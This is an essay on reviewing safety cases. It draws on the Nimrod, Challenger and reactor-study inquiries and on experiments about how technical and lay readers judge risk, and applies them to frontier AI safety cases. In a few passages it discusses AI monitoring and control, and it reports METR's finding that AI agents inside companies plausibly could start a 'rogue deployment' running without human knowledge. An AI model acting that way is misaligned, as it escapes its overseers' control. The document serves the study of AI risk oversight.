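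The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, following Nancy Leveson's advice. This helps counter a developer's confirmation bias but can create the opposite bias. Their rejection of the case is therefore weaker evidence than the flaws they identified, which other readers can check against DeepMind's paper. Nobody applied the same method to a case known to be sound, so the review cannot show how often the method would reject a good one. Bloomfield also co-created Assurance 2.0, so he has an interest in the team's conclusion that the method worked well.

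DeepMind had little part in the review. Mary Phuong, who led the original paper, clarified its intended top-level claim beforehand, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers do not report any response to their findings.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review's date, addresses the same risk but is not a reply to the review. It introduces a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk of misalignment, including from high-risk internal use. The framework requires a safety case only at higher, "critical" levels, so Google could carry out these assessments without writing a new safety case.

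Google cannot simply reuse the 2025 argument for its newer models. In its safety report on Argon, Google says it "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the tracked level (quoted in Zvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google now also describes a platform for monitoring AI agents and responding to problems. A safety case for such a model would have to rely more on control, so a reviewer would need evidence of how often the monitors catch harmful actions and how quickly someone can stop them.

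## Accident inquiries into reviewed safety arguments

The people who reviewed the Gemini case could not check their doubts against an outcome. An accident inquiry starts with the outcome and works back to the accepted argument. Inquiries into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft and of the American space shuttle Challenger both found that people had been confident for poor reasons. A 1978 review of a study of nuclear reactors did not follow an accident, but it examined a much fuller probabilistic argument than either inquiry did.

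### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in the fuselage. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

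BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company implied that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

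The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares several statements in the case with the facts:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and suppress a fire in the affected compartment | The compartment had no such equipment |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
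| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The first three statements are consistent with one another. They describe a pipe that is rarely hot, is covered when hot, and sits beside equipment that would put out a fire. Someone who checked only for consistency would have found nothing wrong, but a mechanic could have corrected all three. A reviewer of an AI safety case can make a check like the mechanic's by asking to see a monitoring system stop a harmful action, instead of reading that the system exists.

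The leak rate shows that a number can have just as little basis in fact. If it applied to the whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. If it applied to each coupling, the discrepancy would be smaller, but anyone with the maintenance records could still have seen that the figure needed checking.

The Nimrod accident is weak evidence that persuasive documents mislead careful readers, because the people who approved the Nimrod safety case had barely read it. Everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

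The 30-year record was also less relevant than it seemed. Engineers had fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. The aircraft had therefore flown with all three for only about half of the 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished. AI developers replace their models far more often than air forces replace aircraft, so an uneventful record is even more likely to come from a different system than the one under review.

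### Haddon-Cave's remedy

Haddon-Cave (2017) restates his recommendations in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Safety cases should become "Risk Cases", to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. They should be short, easy to understand, accessible to the people who use them and proportionate to the danger. The armed forces should write them in-house, with a major role for crews and mechanics.

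He had found that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was good. He was also wary of GSN charts. Some he had seen were yards long, and he warned that a top goal of "the system is safe" can lead people to work backwards from the answer. Even so, he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

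Approvers would have less excuse for not reading shorter cases, although a short case can also leave out awkward facts. Haddon-Cave based the advice to keep cases short on his investigation and expert evidence, not on a trial comparing short cases with long ones. The advice to write cases in-house applies least well to AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already write their own, so their reviewers have more reason to worry that the writers have a stake in the result than that they don't understand the system.

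### Where the Shuttle's 1 in 100,000 came from

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

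The record of earlier rockets suggested otherwise. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Because that count included early design errors, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature rockets. He thought great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk.

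NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the Shuttle did, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, but their own engineers judged failure a thousand times more likely than they did.

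The 1 in 100,000 figure therefore had no probabilistic argument behind it. Nobody had shown how it followed from failure rates or test results, so a disappointing test could not change it. Successful flights were also weak evidence for it. The Shuttle completed 24 flights before Challenger's last. If the true risk was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance of 24 successes, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. The likelihood ratio of 1.27 would move someone undecided between the two figures from 50% to 56% confidence in 1 in 100,000.

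Estimates for the main engines, which did not cause the accident, varied almost as much:

| Who estimated the risk from the main engines | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made a rough estimate from experience. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that at least one new kind of fault would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so the chance of a new kind of fault is 1 in 500 per engine per flight, before counting the faults that engineers knew about but had not fixed. The estimate is crude, but a reader can see which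 assumption to dispute.

The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. collectSPACE reports that NASA's safety office later estimated the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, the chance of 24 successes in a row was only 7%, so either NASA had been lucky or the estimates are somewhat too high.

### How warnings became evidence of safety

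The rubber seals in the booster joints, called O-rings, had eroded on earlier flights. On one flight, hot gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all. Feynman compared this to saying that a new bridge has a safety factor of three after its normal load has cracked a beam a third of the way through.

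Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion. The modelers had fitted a curve to data on a similar material, although some data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. They had also adjusted other numbers until the results matched the erosion seen on past flights, so that match was no reason to trust the model's prediction for the next flight.

The rules for the engines' turbine blades changed in a similar way. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, counts a cracked blade as a failure. NASA first limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which an inspection had found a crack. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. An AI developer could similarly raise a capability threshold as its model approaches it, so reviewers should compare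 the current definition of failure with earlier ones.

In the Shuttle programme, officials could explain each warning with a plausible account of why it was acceptable. These accounts helped keep the very low overall risk figure from being challenged, and the figure made the accounts easy to believe. NASA's use of probabilistic risk analysis grew significantly after the accident (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001).

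Feynman's appendix gives his own views rather than a neutral summary of the commission's. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, the chairman, William Rogers, tried to persuade him to soften it, and Feynman threatened to resign if the commission left it out. His accusation that managers exaggerated "to the point of fantasy" is harder to check than the conflicting estimates and the record of rocket failures.

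### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a much more thorough calculation, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. A group led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the probabilities of many chains of component failures and combined them into an overall risk of reactor accidents, which nobody had done before on such a scale. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that one official, Hanauer, had wondered whether they dared attempt the study before they knew how. Critics later attacked the study for its incomplete data, faulty calculations, limited peer review and misleading comparisons with other risks.

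After letters from Congressman Udall, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) judged the method separately from its results. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the review group had commended the method. He said the review group had no reason to think that Rasmussen's group had estimated the risk too high or too low, but was sure that Rasmussen's group had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

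Widening the uncertainty range can change a decision even when the best estimate stays the same. Suppose analysts' best estimate of an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, and they are 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of 5 either way. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average of the possible risks is about 1 in 62,000. If the range should have been a factor of 30 either way, the average rises to about 1 in 12,000. The high possibilities raise the average much more than the low ones reduce it, so a regulator who cares about expected harm needs to consider the width of the range.

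EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* notes broad agreement but argues that the study most likely overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than 4. This implies that the uncertainty is known quite precisely, which Lewis's group doubted, and the claim came from an industry with an interest in a low figure.

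Rasmussen's group had shown its reasoning, so Lewis's group could accept one part of the work and reject another, whereas a reviewer of NASA's 1 in 100,000 estimate could only accept or reject the total. But the detail in Rasmussen's study also made its precision look more justified than it was. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, warns its inspectors about this. It has seen companies justify doing nothing with impressive probabilistic analysis whose summary did not mention that the data were poor. Its warnings also cover prose, because it has seen authors state an assumption early in a case and treat it as fact later on.

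The problem is likely to be worse for AI because developers have little data on how often monitors miss an unfamiliar attack, whereas reactor analysts had some records of how often pumps and valves fail. Reviewers should therefore expect wider uncertainty ranges in an AI safety case than in a reactor study, and ask for evidence to justify a narrow one.

### Leveson's critique and the replies

Nancy Leveson of MIT, whose papers on safety cases include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), thinks that their purpose encourages such failures. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and may stop when they have enough. Hawkins notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Leveson wants engineers and reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe, starting with the ways it could kill someone, including those its developer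 did not list.

Reviewers may also pick up the author's bias. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should challenge it. Peter Ladkin, another safety specialist, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he added that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that he had seen no systematic difference in how assessors work.

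Ladkin's evidence is personal experience, and a bias that all assessors share would be hard for any of them to notice. But he identifies the right comparison. Leveson's claim implies that regulators wrongly approve more systems when they rely on safety cases than when they check compliance with fixed rules, so testing it would require the rate of wrong approvals under each approach. Challenger gives Ladkin some support, because NASA relied on certification rules and readiness reviews, and officials still treated warnings as reassurance.

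Advocates of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Others reply that defeaters and independent challenge can counter the bias. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose advice the Military Aviation Authority summarises, argues that the system needs both people who can write safety cases and people skilled enough at criticising them to tell strong cases from weak ones.

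Some evidence supports this reply. One practitioner's team found about 25 problems by arguing against its own case, and METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its pilot report. But these examples do not show whether such challenges reduce wrong approvals or how many flaws they miss.

QinetiQ had the independent role in the Nimrod case and signed without reading, so the role itself guarantees little. Haddon-Cave quotes similar evidence from a former railway inspector, who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A regulator could therefore require reviewers to list the claims they tried to disprove, what they checked apart from the developer's documents, and what they found. ONR tells its inspectors to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe", a starting point Leveson would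 probably accept.

### What the inquiries leave out

Governments investigate disasters, so their reports describe bad reviews of systems that failed. They seldom examine bad reviews of safe systems, or good reviews that prevented an accident. This makes it hard to tell which faults matter. Haddon-Cave found a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally, and most of those cases were presumably for aircraft that did not crash. If long, obscure cases are as common for safe aircraft as for unsafe ones, length and obscurity cannot help a reviewer identify the unsafe aircraft.

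Hindsight also makes the fatal hazard easier to spot. Haddon-Cave knew which hazard to look for, but a reader in 2004 would have faced a long list of hazards, many still open. His conclusion that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss is plausible, but nobody can check it. Facts that were available beforehand are stronger evidence: the number of open hazards, the missing fire equipment, the unread reports and Ullian's count of rocket failures.

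The physical cause of an accident can remain in dispute too. Most of XV230's wreckage disappeared, and BAE Systems said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That matters less for judging the safety case, which described fire equipment that did not exist, regardless of where the fuel came from. It is harder to separate the safety case from the budget cuts, years of reorganisation and delays to the replacement aircraft that Haddon-Cave also blamed. Any of these might have led to a careless review of even a well-written case.

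A fairer study would collect safety cases for systems that failed and for similar systems that did not, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask reviewers to judge them. If reviewers rated the two groups the same, the faults that inquiries describe would be poor warning signs. There are too few AI safety cases with known outcomes to do this now. Regulators could prepare by keeping every case they receive, including those for models that never cause trouble, with the reviewers' dated judgements.

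## How technical and lay readers differ

Specialists usually review an AI safety case, but executives, many of whom have little technical background, decide whether to release the model. One might expect a specialist to notice what an argument leaves out and an executive to miss it. An experiment from the 1970s tested a similar assumption by giving students and car mechanics the same incomplete diagram.

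### Fault trees with missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people received a version with three of the named branches removed. Everyone read in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility, and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

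Someone who noticed the gap would move the missing causes into "all other problems". Students with the full tree blamed the starting system, the ignition or mischief for 39% of failures, and other problems for 8%. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under other problems, but they put only 14%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the figures for each group:

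| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected if they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which seems a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, the students made 16% of the necessary adjustment and the mechanics made 41%. Only 29 mechanics took part, so their true advantage could be much smaller or larger. Still, they made less than half of the necessary adjustment, even though they were experts on a familiar machine.

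In a second experiment, people who saw an incomplete tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. This is the more worrying result for a safety case, because a developer that leaves out a hazard, even by accident, may both hide it and lower a reader's estimate of the total risk.

Unlike the people in these experiments, safety reviewers are asked to search for omissions and have weeks to do it. But the car tree included a box for other problems and a warning that the list was incomplete, and a safety case may have neither.

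### Why knowledge helps only partly

A later experiment, the first in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

The other experiments suggest that experts and novices differ in how they judge what a list of causes leaves out. People who had to list many causes of failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to list only a few. Those with little knowledge of the subject seem to have taken the difficulty of listing many causes as a sign that few others existed, while those with more knowledge relied on the causes they had recalled.

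An executive asked to name ten hazards missing from a safety case might struggle and end up more confident in the case. Asking for two or three would be safer, though asking a specialist for more would be reasonable.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers a different explanation for the fault-tree results. People may start by giving every listed possibility an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. An equal share is 14% in a tree with seven branches and 25% in a tree with four, so the share for other problems would rise when branches are removed, even if nobody noticed that anything was missing. This could explain some of the mechanics' apparent success.

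The same habit of starting from equal shares would let a developer influence the result by choosing how to divide the risks. Suppose a safety case has six boxes for kinds of misuse and one for misalignment. A reader with this habit would give misalignment 14% of the total risk, but would give it 50% if all misuse were in one box.

In the five studies behind this explanation, the bias was weaker among people who knew the subject. Leading decision analysts also showed the bias, although they often ask other people for probabilities and so should know the danger well. This suggests that knowledge of AI systems may protect reviewers better than training in probability, but the studies did not compare the two directly.

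A larger test mostly replicated the effect. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans to repeat four experiments from 2003. In one, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting a job. In the original, the median estimate was 40% when the question was whether the applicant would succeed, and 23% when the wording drew attention to all the candidates. Ding and Feldman found the same pattern, but it was weaker.

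Later researchers found no consistent effect of wording in the one experiment that required a decision. In the original results, 23% of people accepted a bet with one wording and 11% with the other. So the way a developer divides up the hazards could change a reviewer's risk estimate without changing the vote on release.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Readers also interpret words for risk differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10% and "very likely" as one above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at an American university what probabilities the IPCC's authors meant by such phrases. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report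 and gave a best, lowest and highest estimate for each.

One group saw only the words, and another could open a table of the official definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence. The table below gives the median best estimates, with the first two groups combined and the last two combined:

| Phrase | Official meaning | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
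|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although "very" was supposed to cut the probability by more than two-thirds. Individual readers also varied widely, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

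Adding numbers helped, but the median of 17% means that at least half the readers still gave "very unlikely" an average above 10%, even though the sentence stated a range below 10%. Double negatives in some sentences are probably not the main cause. One sentence called it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase. Readers' age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain the variation in estimates either.

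*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes similar results from a larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, the public took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When readers had a separate table of definitions, only 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" were in the intended range, below 10%. When the sentence itself included the range, still only 32% were.

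Where the numbers appear strongly affects how readers interpret a probability phrase. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public statements from American intelligence reports. They compared four formats: words alone, a link to a table, a range that appeared when the mouse was over the phrase, and a range in brackets after the phrase. They measured how much the range each reader gave for a phrase overlapped the official one. For example, a reader's range of 1–15% and an official range of 5–20% share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

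The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with brackets. The other two formats made little difference, probably because people did not use them. In Budescu's large survey, readers opened the table of definitions only one time in eight. If a company defines "very low" in an appendix, most readers will probably miss the definition.

Readers in the brackets group could have scored 100% by copying the printed range, so 66% is not impressive. It may also be a poor measure of how well they understood the risk. But printing the range does get many more people to start from the author's meaning.

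### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic described the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low" but "not negligible", which sets an upper and a lower limit but leaves the reader to supply both numbers. The climate experiments did not test these words, so they don't show that readers would take "very low" to mean 33%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that the meaning people give to such a phrase can depend on how common they think the event is. Most people would probably choose a much smaller number for an AI catastrophe than for a heat wave.

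The errors in the climate experiments would make a lay reader too cautious. Suppose a developer writes that dangerous behaviour is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "very likely" to stop it. By the IPCC's definitions, the risk is below 10% of 10%, or 1%. The median reader who saw only the words would put it at 33% of 14%, or 4.6%. If the sentences also gave the numbers, the estimate would be 17% of 10%, or 1.7%. Combining medians gives only a rough guide, but both misreadings raise the estimated risk.

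The official scales are also too coarse for catastrophic risks. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. A yearly risk of 1 in 200 and one of 1 in 10 million would get the same label, although the first is 50,000 times the second. A developer could solve this by adding a range to its own phrase, such as "very low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year)". Budescu recommends that authors always give a range and narrow it when the evidence allows. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves.

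These problems also affect specialists, who do not share one vocabulary either. "Very unlikely" means below 10% to the IPCC and 5–20% to American intelligence agencies, so a 15% risk is "very unlikely" only by the agencies' definition. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters who had learned to connect particular phrases with particular numbers, but whose interpretations varied as much as other people's when the context changed. METR also switched between "low" and "very low" in its first review of Anthropic.

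Budescu's and Wintle's experiments had no group of specialists, so they cannot show whether AI researchers would agree more closely than the public about what "very low" means. A company could test this in an afternoon by asking the people who wrote its risk report, and those who approved it, to separately write down the probability they think the phrase means.

### What to show an executive

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers show executives the confidence in a safety case visually instead of in text, as far as possible. The idea is sensible, since a coloured diagram could direct a busy reader to the weakest claims. But their executive summary reports no trial with executives, and the fault-tree experiments give a reason to run one. The car fault tree was also a visual display, and people who saw an incomplete version mostly failed to notice the omissions. Colouring the weak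 claims in a diagram would not reveal missing ones, so the diagram would need a separate box for hazards that nobody has analysed, with an estimate of how much risk they might add.

An executive also needs to know how high the risk could be if the argument is wrong. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the yearly chance of a serious attack is at most 1%. If that claim is false, the chance might be 10%. The overall chance could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the claim is false, so a display with only the 1% and the 90% would leave out the most important number, the 10%.

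A trial could give some executives the diagram and others the same content as a page of text, and omit an important hazard from half of the versions. Specialists should take part too, because otherwise nobody would know whether an executive's mistake came from a lack of technical knowledge or from the display.

The questions would need careful wording. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged how deadly various illnesses and accidents were. When asked how many of every 100,000 people who had a heart attack died of it, they gave an average of about 13,000. When asked how many people survived for each one who died, they gave answers equivalent to about 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250. An executive who seems to underestimate a risk may therefore have understood the safety case but been misled by the wording of the question.

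### What the news selects, and what "plausibly" leaves out

Most lay people will learn about a safety case from the news and never read it. Slovic and colleagues report that students and members of an American civic group thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two American newspapers had a similar bias, printing about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

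People's estimates of the number of deaths from each cause correlated closely with the number reported in newspapers (about 0.70). The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for the true number of deaths. This may mean that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk, but Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that editors may also print what their readers already worry about.

Two headlines about METR's November review show how this selection can work for AI. ETV Bharat's was *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Brinsa's was *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Each fairly summarises something METR found, but neither mentions that METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. That judgement was unchanged, so it was hardly newsworthy, but someone who saw only the headlines would probably think METR was more alarmed than it was.

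Developers can have a similar effect without help from journalists. Slovic and colleagues recount how leading genetic researchers in the 1970s raised the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape. The public praised them at first, but the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A risk report that describes nine ways a model could cause a catastrophe may likewise make all nine easier to imagine, and so seem more probable. This is a good reason to give a probability for each scenario, though not to keep the scenarios secret.

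Technical readers have a different reason to ask for numbers. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to four companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

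"Plausibly" is not on the IPCC's scale, and it could mean 5% or 60%. A specialist who wants to know whether the risk has doubled by the next report has no figures to compare. An analyst could try to estimate the risk by dividing one detailed scenario into steps, using test results to estimate how far the model could get at each step, and combining the figures. That would invite the errors that come with splitting a danger into stages, and METR may have judged that its evidence could show that something was possible but not how probable. METR could still have given a range, as Anthropic did in its pilot report. METR also wrote a private report for each company, so the companies' own specialists may have had more information than outside ones.

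### When experts are too sure

Specialists who do supply numbers are often too confident in them, as lay people are. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73%. Another group, which first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, did better but was still overconfident.

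The evidence on experts is thinner. In 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If their errors were independent, well-calibrated experts would have less than a 1% chance of all missing. But all seven were judging the same embankment and may have shared a mistaken assumption, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Slovic and colleagues add that the Reactor Safety Study, which understated its uncertainty, set its ranges with a procedure that had produced strong overconfidence in experiments.

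Experts do not always judge probabilities badly, but Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in their research review, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, that they often do when they have little relevant data or seldom learn how their predictions turned out. Both conditions apply to catastrophic risks from AI. Reviewers may see nothing go wrong for years after approving a dangerous model, and they will probably never find out if a model they rejected was safe.

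A technical background is therefore most useful for checking the parts of a safety case where specialists get feedback, such as whether a test works or a monitor catches a planted attack. It is less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody has shown that technical and lay readers would judge the same safety argument differently, because none of these experiments gave the same one to both groups. Companies nevertheless often assume that executives need a story and specialists need numbers.
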